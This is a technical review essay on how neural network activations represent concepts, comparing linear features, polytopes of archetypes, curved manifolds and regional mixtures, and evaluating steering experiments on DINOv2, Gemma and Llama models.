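The new weights, in brackets, are again non-negative and sum to one, so the output is a convex combination of the same archetypes for every input.

This premise is too easy to satisfy without further conditions. A value vector in this model has 64 numbers, so a large enough simplex (the equivalent of a triangle in higher dimensions) with 65 corners contains every value vector the head can compute. The corners might be far from any actual value vector and mean nothing. The premise is informative about concepts only if the archetypes lie close to actual value vectors and the outputs fill the space between them. The attention mechanism doesn't ensure either condition,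 and the derivation applies equally to a transformer with random weights.

Attention is also only one source of the activation, because the residual stream includes the initial embedding and the outputs of the feedforward blocks. Each feedforward output is a sum of one vector per neuron, multiplied by that neuron's activity. Unlike value vectors, these vectors are model weights, so they are the same for every input. The linear account assumes this form, a sum of fixed vectors with varying strengths, although the architecture doesn't guarantee that the sum is sparse. An argument from architecture therefore supports linear features at least as well as it supports archetypes.

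Normalisation causes a further problem, which Fel and colleagues partly acknowledge. A linear map with an offset preserves convex combinations, but LayerNorm, the normalisation in DINOv2, does not, because it divides each activation by a number that depends on that activation. Its outputs all lie on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), where no point is an exact convex combination of others, so a polytope can only approximate the activations after this step.

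### Three tests on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on activations from the last layer, using images from the ImageNet validation set.

The researchers first found that a straight line between two tokens' activations quickly gets far from any real activation, while the shortest route through a network linking each activation to its nearest neighbours stays close to the data. They interpret this route as a series of small steps along the faces of polytopes.

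A path through real activations will stay close to real activations whatever shape they form, including a circle or a set of linear features. The straight line's failure to stay close to them is a difficulty for the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of polytopes is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The hypothesis could still hold if the tokens have different active groups, or if the activations are so thinly spread in 768 dimensions that even a point inside the polytope has no close neighbour. One test would be to compare straight lines between tokens that share the same active groups with lines between tokens that don't.

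For the second test they used archetypal analysis, a method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994, as Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*. Given data points xᵢ, it looks for archetypes aₖ and two sets of weights such that

aₖ = Σᵢ bₖᵢxᵢ and xᵢ ≈ Σₖ sᵢₖaₖ

where both sets of weights are non-negative and sum to one. Each archetype is a mixture of data points, and each data point is approximately a mixture of archetypes. Wedenborg, Hinrich and Mørup (2026), in *Efficient and Generalizable Archetypal Analysis for Discrete Data*, describe the archetypes as extreme but still realistic cases, because they can't lie outside the hull of the data. Adding archetypes approximates that hull more closely, though *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls* (2014) warns that the fitting problem can have many local minima.

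With about ten archetypes per image, archetypal analysis reconstructed the tokens as accurately as the sparse autoencoder, or better. Fel and colleagues find this striking because archetypal analysis has to obey stricter rules. In other respects it had a large advantage:

| | Archetypal analysis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | About 10, fitted separately to each image | 32,000, the same for all images |
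| Vectors used per token | Up to 10 | About 8 |
| Weights | Non-negative, sum to one | Non-negative |
| How it finds the weights | Optimisation on the same tokens | One pass through a trained encoder |

Ten archetypes for each of the 1.4 million images would add up to 14 million. The autoencoder was also at a disadvantage, because restricting decoder vectors to the hull tends to worsen reconstruction. In Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, the restriction lowered the share of variance explained from 57% to 54% on DINOv2 and from 94% to 76% on the language model Pythia-160M.

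A better comparison would be PCA on each image separately. Ten archetypes lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, and PCA finds the nine-dimensional flat space with the lowest possible error. So PCA with nine components would do at least as well as ten archetypes on every image. The result therefore shows that an image's tokens lie close to a flat space of few dimensions, as the earlier plots suggested. To learn whether they form a polytope in that space, we would need to know how much larger the error is with convex weights than with PCA. The test also used a single group of archetypes per image, so it doesn't address whether contributions from several groups are added together.

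The third test was for blocks. The researchers clustered the archetypes by how often they were active on the same tokens and found distinct groups, but they had found little sign of such groups in the autoencoder's codes. The result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, clustering puts similar items next to each other, so it can make blocks appear in data that have little group structure. Judging these blocks would require a comparison with shuffled data. Second, the blocks may reflect parts of the picture. In a photo of a rabbit on grass, patches of fur would use one set of archetypes and patches of grass another. Under the hypothesis, the groups should be things like animal, colour and texture, which all contribute to the same patch, with weights that sum to one in *each* group. The archetypal analysis made the weights sum to one across all groups together, so it couldn't show this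 structure.

Fel and colleagues call the three results "compatible evidence, not proof". They present the hypothesis as a working hypothesis based on observations of one model, and they decline to say that their findings contradict the linear representation hypothesis. None of the tests involved intervening on the model.

DINOv2 may also be an unusually favourable case. During training, one part of the model compares whole images with 128,000 learned prototypes, and another compares masked patches with a separate set of 128,000. Each comparison produces softmax weights over the prototypes. Fel and colleagues suggest that this encourages the model to represent tokens as mixtures of landmarks. If so, models trained without prototypes may not have the same geometry. However, the prototypes constrain the activations only loosely, because a small nonlinear network sits between them. The weights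 describe how well a token matches each prototype, and the model doesn't build the activation by averaging prototypes. Repeating the three tests on an image model trained without prototypes would show how much the prototypes affect the results.

### Concepts as corners and the limits of steering

If the hypothesis is right, a concept is a point, or a region around a few points, rather than a direction. A concept's strength in an activation depends on how close the activation is to the archetype, or on the archetype's weight in the mixture.

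Linear probes would still work. In head 1's triangle, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the weight of the corner (2, 0) is half the first coordinate, so a linear probe can read it. Linear probes can read the corner weights of any simplex. Their success is therefore compatible with archetypes, as it is with curves.

The two accounts differ more clearly about steering. A linear feature has no built-in maximum, so we can keep adding its vector. With archetypes, steering should have its full effect when the activation reaches the archetype, and pushing further should take the activation out of the polytope. Suppose we start at (0.5, 0.5) in the triangle and want to reach the archetype at (2, 0), which is 1.58 away. Moving straight towards it gets us there. If we add multiples of the fixed vector (1, 0) instead, the path looks like this:

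| Multiple added | Position | Distance to the archetype | Inside the triangle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | Yes |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | On the edge |
| 1.5 | (2, 0.5) | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | (3.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | No |

The distance falls, reaches a minimum outside the triangle and then rises again. Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why the benefit of steering with an autoencoder's latents often levels off or reverses at high strengths. They recommend steering towards a landmark and stopping there.

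Steering effects can also level off for reasons unrelated to archetypes. As we add larger multiples of *v* to an activation, normalisation makes the result approach a vector in the direction of *v*, so further additions hardly change it. Output probabilities also can't rise above one. The hypothesis makes a sharper prediction about where the effect should peak. If researchers located an archetype from the activations alone, the best steering strength for each input should be the one that brings its activation closest to that archetype, so inputs that start at different distances should need different strengths. Fel and colleagues illustrate the saturation with a diagram but don't report a steering experiment.

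### One hexagon, two decompositions

Even if the activations did form a Minkowski sum, we might not be able to work out which polytopes produced it. One example is the regular hexagon with corners at (±1, 0), (±0.5, 0.87) and (±0.5, −0.87).

The hexagon is the sum of three segments of length one, each centred on the origin, in the directions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). Choosing one end from each segment gives eight sums. Six are the corners of the hexagon, and the other two both equal its centre.

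The same hexagon is also the sum of two triangles. One has corners (−0.5, −0.29), (0.5, −0.29) and (0, 0.58), and the other is the same triangle upside down. Adding each corner of one triangle to each corner of the other gives nine sums. Six are the corners of the hexagon, and the other three are all at its centre.

| | Three segments | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Possible meaning | Three linear features, each with a minimum and a maximum | Two concepts with three archetypes each |
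| The point (1, 0) | Two features at one end, the third at the opposite end | One archetype from each concept |

The segments represent the linear account and the triangles the archetypal one, yet both produce exactly the same set of activations. So we may not be able to tell which account is right, even if we know the shape of activation space perfectly.

Fel and colleagues explain the ambiguity with support functions. The support function of a set gives, for each direction *u*, the largest value of x · u over all points *x* in the set. When we add two sets, we can choose the maximizing point from each separately, so their support functions add. For the hexagon in the direction (1, 0), the segments give 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 and the triangles give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Recovering the polytopes means splitting the sum's support function into one for each polytope, and there is usually more than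 one way to do this.

The proof accepts any split of a support function into smaller functions, but each part must itself be the support function of some set. A triangle, for example, can only be split into smaller copies of itself, apart from shifts. The paper's own example also shows only a mild ambiguity, because dividing one side of a rectangle into two shorter parallel segments changes the number of parts but not their directions. The hexagon is a more serious case because its two decompositions consist of different shapes.

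The result concerns only which activations are possible, but we can also measure how often each activation occurs in real data. If all combinations of ends or corners were equally common, 25% of activations would lie at the centre of the hexagon under the segment account and 33% under the triangle account. Using these frequencies to tell the accounts apart requires an assumption about how the features combine, and the uniqueness theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg requires a similar one.

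Fel and colleagues also suggest examining the model's attention weights and the separate outputs of each head, which give each head's exact contribution for any single input. Researchers could also use these to test the missing premise, by fitting a small set of archetypes to one head's outputs on many images and checking how well the set reconstructs that head's outputs on new images. If each image needed its own archetypes, the polytopes would describe individual inputs rather than the model's concepts.

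### Minkowski sums without corners

Later work has kept the Minkowski sum but mostly dropped the archetypes. For example, the block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues assume regions that can be curved and don't need corners. In a post about that work, Fel, Kowal and Byun again mention Gärdenfors and give the example of a tree, which can vary in size, species and season. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses sums of subspaces to study models that control robots.

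*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., November 2026) applies the idea to language models. It defines a "weak" linear representation hypothesis, in which activations form a Minkowski sum of nearly orthogonal manifolds, only some of which are rays, the shape that a linear feature produces. The paper also proposes a way to separate the rays from the other manifolds without knowing the decomposition. Making a linear feature slightly stronger moves the activation further along its ray, whereas changing the value on a circle around the origin moves the activation at right angles to its own direction. Projecting the activation onto the directions in which activations can vary locally should therefore keep the rays and remove the circles.

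They checked this on a small network trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. The network used circles for the addition and rays for the list. When they kept only the part of the activation along the local directions, the network still reproduced the list, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the other part preserved the addition but badly damaged the list. The network had more dimensions than it needed, so it didn't have to use superposition.

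This method can separate linear features from curves but wouldn't separate them from filled polytopes. An activation inside the hexagon can move in every direction in the plane, whether the hexagon comes from three segments or two triangles, so the method would keep all of it in both cases.

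## Simplices and local regions in language models

The Minkowski hypothesis came from work on an image model, but researchers have reported polytopes in language models too. In the best-known report, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that a set of categories such as mammals, birds and fish forms a simplex. The corners stand for concepts, as in the Minkowski hypothesis, but the argument does not require activations to lie between them.

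### A vector for "animal"

Some of the same researchers had used pairs such as "king" and "queen" to define the causal inner product. "Animal" has no counterpart, so they instead specify how its vector should affect the model's output. Adding the vector to the final activation should make every animal word more likely relative to every non-animal word, without changing the relative odds of two animal words or of two non-animal words.

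Adding a vector changes a token's score by the vector's dot product with that token's output vector. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and all other words must share a lower one. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that the lower value is zero. The higher value then fixes the vector's length, which the vector needs in order to be a corner of a polytope.

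For example, suppose the output vectors are (2, 2) for "robin", (2, −2) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "oak", in coordinates where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product:

| Vector added | Change in score, "robin" | Change in score, "dog" | Change in score, "oak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal: (2, 0) | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Bird: (2, 2) | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mammal: (2, −2) | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Bird minus animal: (0, 2) | +4 | −4 | 0 |

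Park and colleagues prove that the bird vector must be the animal vector plus an offset at right angles to it. The offset separates birds from other animals, and adding the animal vector must not affect that distinction. Under the causal inner product, the same vector can be used to measure a distinction and to change it, so the animal vector and the offset must have a dot product of zero.

They prove that a set of mutually exclusive categories forms a simplex if the model can give those categories any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for birds, mammals and fish lay on one line, no step along that line could make fish more likely without changing the odds between birds and mammals. If the vectors form a triangle, a step towards the fish corner, at right angles to the opposite side, does this. Being a simplex is a modest property, though, since any three points that aren't on a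 line form a triangle.

### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-2B, which has 2,048-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

For each category, the researchers estimated a vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. In Gemma, held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the average for held-out members dropped to about 0. This is good evidence that the words in a category share a component.

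They then added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the final activation. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the reptile-mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for individual pairs often changed by a factor of three or more. The changes also depend only on the output vectors, not on the prompt, so this experiment doesn't show how the model computes its final activation.

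In both models, the cosine similarity between a category's vector and the offset of its subcategory was close to zero under the causal inner product, but not under the ordinary dot product.

### Nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reply in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry appears almost everywhere. They replaced the animal categories with five lists of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and again found right angles and a simplex. They also found both for the animal categories when they used random, untrained output vectors.

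One reason is that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In *n* dimensions, their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B. Another reason is whitening, which implements the causal inner product by rescaling the output vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. In a model with as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the output vectors orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would then pass the test.

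*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates this with a vocabulary of six letters, in which *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs" and *a* is also a "lant". Let the letters have orthogonal vectors of length one, and let each category's vector be the average of its members. The blegg vector then has a dot product of 1/3 with the lant vector and 1/3 with itself, so it is orthogonal to the lant's offset. (The original example adds the letters' vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2 instead of 0, but averaging repairs it.)

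Simplices are even easier to get by chance. A few random points in a 2,048-dimensional space almost always form one, and another random point almost never falls inside it.

The critics also reported that joy looked orthogonal to sadness, although we might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park answered that the critics' plot contained no estimate of the joy vector. Using their word lists, Park found a cosine similarity of 0.22 between joy and sadness. The similarity between sadness and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68, which is far from orthogonal. Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and a later version of the paper added several.

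To work out what these baselines should give if the vectors carry no meaning, we can assign every word a random unit vector orthogonal to the others. A child category contains 30 words, its parent contains those 30 and 30 more, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

| Test | Parent · child | Parent · parent | Cosine of parent and offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parent, all words | 1/60 | 1/60 | 0 |
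| Unrelated parent of 60 words | 0 | 1/60 | −0.58 |
| True parent, separate random 70% samples | 1/60 | 1/42 | −0.24 |

The first row shows that orthogonality follows from set inclusion alone. A set containing "dog", "sandwich" and "running" would pass the test as a subcategory of any larger list that contains all three words.

The second row is a baseline in which Park and colleagues gave each category a randomly chosen parent. The cosine moved far from zero, which they took as a sign that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial because a random parent's dot product with the child is about zero but its dot product with itself is positive, so the cosine has to be negative.

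The third row shows a better baseline, in which the researchers drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category. With shuffled output vectors, the cosine was around −0.2, close to the value expected from the arithmetic. With Gemma's real vectors, it stayed near zero, and Park concludes that the semantic hierarchy itself produces the orthogonality.

The real vectors do pass a test that random ones fail, but they could do so mainly because the words in a category resemble each other. Two samples of animal words then have nearly the same average, and the sampling error that lowers the cosine mostly disappears. What remains is a mild condition. If a parent consists of equal numbers of birds and mammals, with average vectors *b* and *m*, its dot product with the offset for birds is

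½(b + m) · ½(b − m) = ¼(‖b‖² − ‖m‖²)

This is zero whenever the two averages are equally long.

Nava and Wyart (2026) showed in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that word statistics can produce the same pattern, using the kind of theory that explains the circle of months. They constructed vectors from a table in which the association between two words falls exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet. Park and colleagues' test gave angles close to 90 degrees for these vectors, as it did for Gemma's. Symmetry partly explains this. If "bird" and "fish" are both one step below "animal", they have the same dot product with it, so "animal" is orthogonal to their difference. The geometry may still be useful to the model, but its presence doesn't show that the model uses it.

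On simplices, Park replied that the paper's contribution was to define concept vectors with a length, and that polytopes follow from this definition. The theory predicts that the output vectors of a category's words gather at its corner, but Gemma's are somewhat spread out around it. Even perfect agreement would barely test the Minkowski hypothesis, which requires activations that lie *between* the corners.

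### A polytope in every softmax layer

Language models use the interior of one polytope, the convex hull of their output vectors. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes each final activation by a second set of coordinates, the average of all the output vectors, each weighted by the probability the model gives its token. This average is a convex combination, so it always lies in the hull.

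Mixing two activations has a different effect from mixing these averages. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 80%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 19%, and another swaps the two cities' probabilities. The midpoint of the activations gives each token the geometric mean of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, which comes to 24% for each city and 52% for "the". The midpoint of the averages gives 40.5% for each city and leaves "the" at 19%. Park and colleagues saw this pattern in a real language model, where halfway between two activations the model favoured words that fitted both contexts. So if a final activation were a mixture of two archetypes, the model's prediction wouldn't be the same mixture of their predictions.

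The hull also limits what a model can predict. If a token's output vector is a convex combination of others, its score is a weighted average of their scores and can never be the highest. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that a softmax layer can represent every prediction split equally among *k* tokens only if its space can contain a polytope with one corner per token in which any *k* corners form a face. But every softmax model has a hull, trained or not, so the hull isn't evidence that *concepts* are polytopes.

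### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A token has one output vector, but its activations vary with context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how the activations of about 1,000 words shifted when the prompt changed, for example from a neutral one to one about feelings. The single direction that best explained these shifts accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variation. A method that gives each part of activation space its own directions might therefore describe activations better than one that uses the same directions everywhere.

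In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues do this with mixtures of factor analyzers, a statistical method from the 1990s. It models the activations as many overlapping clouds. An activation in region *k* has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are its own few directions, and *z* contains the coordinates along them. Each region is a Gaussian, densest at its centre and stretched along its directions. For a new activation, the method calculates the probability that it belongs to each region. In practice, this usually describes the activation as one centre plus a local offset.

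The researchers fitted 12 mixtures to residual-stream activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region, and was trained on 100 million activations.

They then had a language model label 250 regions from each mixture as narrow or broad. One narrow region is centred on the token "National". Moving towards its centre promotes words such as "Museum" and "Association", while one of its directions promotes words related to sports leagues and another promotes words related to committees and Congress. One broad region covers film and book genres. Mixtures with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones. Gemma's regions tended to be narrow, while most of Llama's were broad even with 32,000 regions. The number of regions the researcher chooses therefore partly determines how finely the method divides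 the space, as happens with feature splitting in autoencoders.

Some concepts span several regions. In the mixtures with 8,000 regions, 61% of the regions examined shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

These regions differ from the polytopes of the Minkowski hypothesis. The reconstruction does contain a convex combination of the regions' centres, because the region probabilities sum to one, but these weights measure uncertainty about which region an activation belongs to. The regions have no corners, and the method doesn't add a point from one group of regions to a point from another. To represent both a text's topic and its language, it would therefore need a separate region for each combination, or the two would have to share the local directions.

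### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the components of a mixture isolate information that the model uses. They changed a few selected components and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. Three of the four tasks concerned facts about places, and the fourth concerned the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They used distributed alignment search, the method that worked best for sentiment, as a supervised comparison.

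| Model and task | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

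The mixtures beat the autoencoders on all eight tasks. However, the researchers fitted the mixtures for this test on the benchmark's own training data and took the autoencoder scores from the benchmark's paper, so the mixtures may have had an advantage. Ordinary PCA beat the mixture on answer position in Llama, with a score of 74.3.

In Gemma, the centres alone did as well as the full mixture on the three tasks about places, but on the answer position task, the score fell from 80 to 39 without the local directions. A list of regions therefore doesn't fully describe what the model uses, even on these few tasks.

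To steer with a mixture, the researchers moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre, much as Fel and colleagues recommend for archetypes. To steer with an autoencoder, they added a latent's decoder vector. A language model rated the continuations of "I think that" for fluency and for how well they matched a description of the region or latent. The mixtures' median score was roughly double the autoencoders' in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, apart from one layer. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better than both. Part of the gap between mixtures and autoencoders may come from the descriptions, because the researchers wrote new ones for the regions and used existing ones for the latents.

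They also judged how much of each decomposition people could interpret in context, weighting the parts by length. The interpretable share was 96% for the mixtures and 29% for the autoencoders. But a mixture has only two parts to judge, a centre and an offset, while an autoencoder has many.

These results support steering towards positions as well as along directions. They don't favour polytopes over curves, because a chain of Gaussian regions can follow either.

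### What a direct test would involve

No direct test of the Minkowski hypothesis on a language model appears to have been published. The closest work looks for "belief geometries", simplices in which each corner stands for a possible hidden state of the process that produced the text. An activation's position in the simplex gives the probability of each state. Small transformers develop such simplices when trained on sequences from a process with a few hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for them in Gemma-2-9B by grouping latents and fitting simplices with a neural version of archetypal analysis, and selected 13 groups for closer study. Even a confirmed simplex would be only one of the polytopes that the Minkowski hypothesis adds together.

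To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could fit groups of archetypes to one layer's activations on a large sample of text, requiring the weights in each active group to be non-negative and sum to one. They would then keep the archetypes fixed and measure the error in reconstructing activations from new text. They would compare this error with that of a model that uses the same subspaces but allows any weights. If the hypothesis is right, constraining the weights should add little error.

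Archetypes differ from separate linear features because their weights must sum to one. Suppose a group has archetypes for birds, mammals and fish. Linear features could have strengths of 0.3 for both bird and mammal in one text, and 0.9 for both in another. In a Minkowski group, the weights would have to be 0.5 and 0.5 in both texts. Researchers could write prompts that make a bird gradually more likely than a mammal, and check whether weight moves from the mammal archetype to the bird archetype while the total stays at one. They would need to fix the archetypes beforehand, because adding the zero vector to the group would let the other weights have any total up to one.

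If the Minkowski hypothesis is right, the contributions of different groups should also add together, so changing a bird to a fish should move the activation by the same vector whether the animal is brown or grey. The linear hypothesis predicts this too, so finding it wouldn't favour the Minkowski hypothesis, although failing to find it could count against it. Because different polytopes can have the same sum, researchers would also need to repeat the fit on individual attention heads. They should run the same procedure on random categories and on an untrained model, since both produced simplices in Golechha and colleagues' experiments.

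## Steering along straight lines and along curves

A linear probe can succeed whether a concept is represented as a direction, a curve or a polytope. Steering is a better test, because the accounts predict different results when we move an activation between two concepts or past one of them.

### From Monday to Thursday

On the circle of days, which has a radius of one, Monday is at 0 degrees and Thursday is at 154. Adding a growing multiple of the vector from Monday to Thursday moves the activation from Monday along a straight line. Halfway to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre.

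| Account | Halfway to Thursday | Well past Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one feature per day | A blend of Monday and Thursday | Thursday keeps getting stronger, without limit |
| Manifold | Off the curve | Still off the curve (following the curve would lead to Friday) |
| Minkowski, one archetype per day | A valid mixture of Monday and Thursday | Outside the polytope |

We can test for a curve by steering to the midpoint, which is abnormal only under the manifold account. We can also test for a limit by steering past Thursday, since the linear account is the only one in which the path continues beyond that point.

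But an abnormal activation doesn't have to produce an abnormal output. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, even inside the circle. If a model used only the angle, the straight path would still pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, but each would be the nearest day for only 14% of the line, compared with 33% of the arc.

### Paths that follow activations or outputs

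In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the last token's activations at layer 28 of 32. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages, using the 64 leading principal components. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions, which for the day questions give a probability for each day and one for all other tokens combined.

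They treat each way of steering as the shortest path under some metric, meaning a rule for how long a small step counts at each point. Straight steering uses ordinary length. The other two metrics are:

- Density: (length of step)² / (α × density + β), where the density says how common such activations are. Steps through regions the model rarely uses count as longer.
- Pullback: (change in the output distribution)² + ε × (length of step)². Steps that leave the output unchanged count for almost nothing.

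In the circle example, the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 1.95 long and the arc is 2.69 long. The arc becomes the shorter route if distance off the circle counts for more than 1.4 times its ordinary length.

In practice, the researchers didn't compute shortest paths under these metrics. For the density metric, they moved the activation along the fitted curve, a method they call manifold steering. For the pullback metric, they started with a straight path and adjusted it until the model's outputs followed the curve of natural outputs.

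Manifold steering moved the model's answer through the neighbouring days in order. Under straight steering, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers compared the output *p* at each of 50 points with the nearest distribution *q* on the output curve:

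−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

This is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 0.35 if one puts all its probability on a single day and the other is split evenly between that day and another. The sum over the 50 points is the path's energy. The last two columns of the table show how closely the straight line and the adjusted path followed the curve through the activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

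| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, manifold | R², straight line | R², adjusted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Manifold steering lowered the energy by a factor of about 2.8 on average. But even the straight path's energy for days averaged only 0.02 per point, so most of its outputs were close to natural ones.

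The researchers also gave the model random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, whose layout it had to learn from the prompt. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted position along that axis and hardly changed it along the other. Since the words were arbitrary, this geometry can't have come directly from word statistics in training.

### Is it the curvature?

The straight path is a sensible baseline, and the adjusted path started as a straight line, so the procedure didn't start from the result it was meant to find. But straight and manifold steering differed in more than the shape of their paths. Manifold steering changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the whole activation. Losing the rest of the activation may have caused some of the unnatural outputs. A straight path within the same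 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

A fitted curve also has more freedom than a line. The curve is fitted through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday as well, while the line uses only Monday and Thursday. A chain of straight segments through the same four averages would use the same information without being a smooth curve. The middle of each segment would still be 0.90 of the radius from the circle's center, so the chain would probably do nearly as well. The chain should also work if each of the seven days has its own linear feature, because each segment turns one day's feature down and the next one's up. Separate features would also explain why the straight path jumps from Monday to Thursday, since a blend of those two features contains no Tuesday.

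The adjusted paths have a similar weakness, because a path that produces "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday" has to pass through activations that make the model give those answers, whatever their geometry. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also had to penalise unusual activation lengths. Without the penalty, the optimisation could find a shortcut through very long activations, so natural outputs evidently don't require activations on the curve.

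Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, steered the same model on the same four tasks without labelled averages or a preset order. Instead, they learned a metric from differences between the model's outputs. Their paths had lower energy than the baselines by a factor of 12 for days and 2.4 for months, but higher energy for letters and ages. They claim only that a useful approximation can be learned, not that a true smooth manifold exists.

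These experiments are good evidence that Llama responds to the arrangement of values in these concepts. They provide little evidence about how many features are curved, because the researchers chose concepts with a known order and steered close to the output, where the concept was the answer. The paths also stopped at the target's average, so the experiments didn't test overshooting, where the linear and Minkowski accounts differ.

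### Changing a model's belief about a distribution

Steering can also change properties that the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so its outputs showed which mean and standard deviation it had inferred. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve.

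The researchers took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and tried to move the mean to 500 by adding half the vector from the average activation for 300 to the average activation for 700. The mean rose, but the predictions also became much more spread out. Moving along a curve fitted through the average activations kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. An independent reproduction found the same difference.

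It isn't obvious why the straight path fails here. As with "Paris" and "Berlin", the midpoint of two final activations should give the rescaled geometric mean of their predictions, ignoring normalisation. For two normal distributions with standard deviations of 100, this is

√(exp(−(x − 300)²/20,000) × exp(−(x − 700)²/20,000)) ∝ exp(−(x − 500)²/20,000)

which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, exactly what the researchers wanted. Small departures from the normal shape could explain the failure. If the model spread just 1% of its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999, the standard deviation at the midpoint would be about 194. Normalisation would more likely narrow the distribution, because the midpoint is usually shorter than the two ends, and lengthening it sharpens the probabilities. The wider spread may therefore come from how the model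 treats unlikely numbers. It can't come from later layers mishandling an unfamiliar activation, because no layers remain.

The result of another test in the same study is a problem for all three accounts. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then added the two displacements to predict activations for other combinations, but the predictions didn't match the real activations. If the mean and the standard deviation were separate concepts, their contributions should add, whether the concepts are represented as directions, curves or polytopes. The manifold account can avoid the problem by treating the two as a single concept that lies on a surface.

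### Where a straight line is good enough

Even a concept that a probe reads perfectly may have no fixed steering direction. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, gives the example of a helix, (t, cos t, sin t). A probe can read *t* directly from the first coordinate. But to increase *t* while staying on the helix, we must move in the direction (1, −sin t, cos t), and half a turn later the last two components of this direction have reversed.

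Over short distances, it makes little difference whether steering follows a straight line or the curve. The arc between neighbouring days of the week is 3% longer than the straight line, while the arc between Monday and Thursday is 38% longer. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses this kind of ratio to decide when to steer a language model's persona along a curve, and shows a pair of personas for which the two paths nearly coincide.

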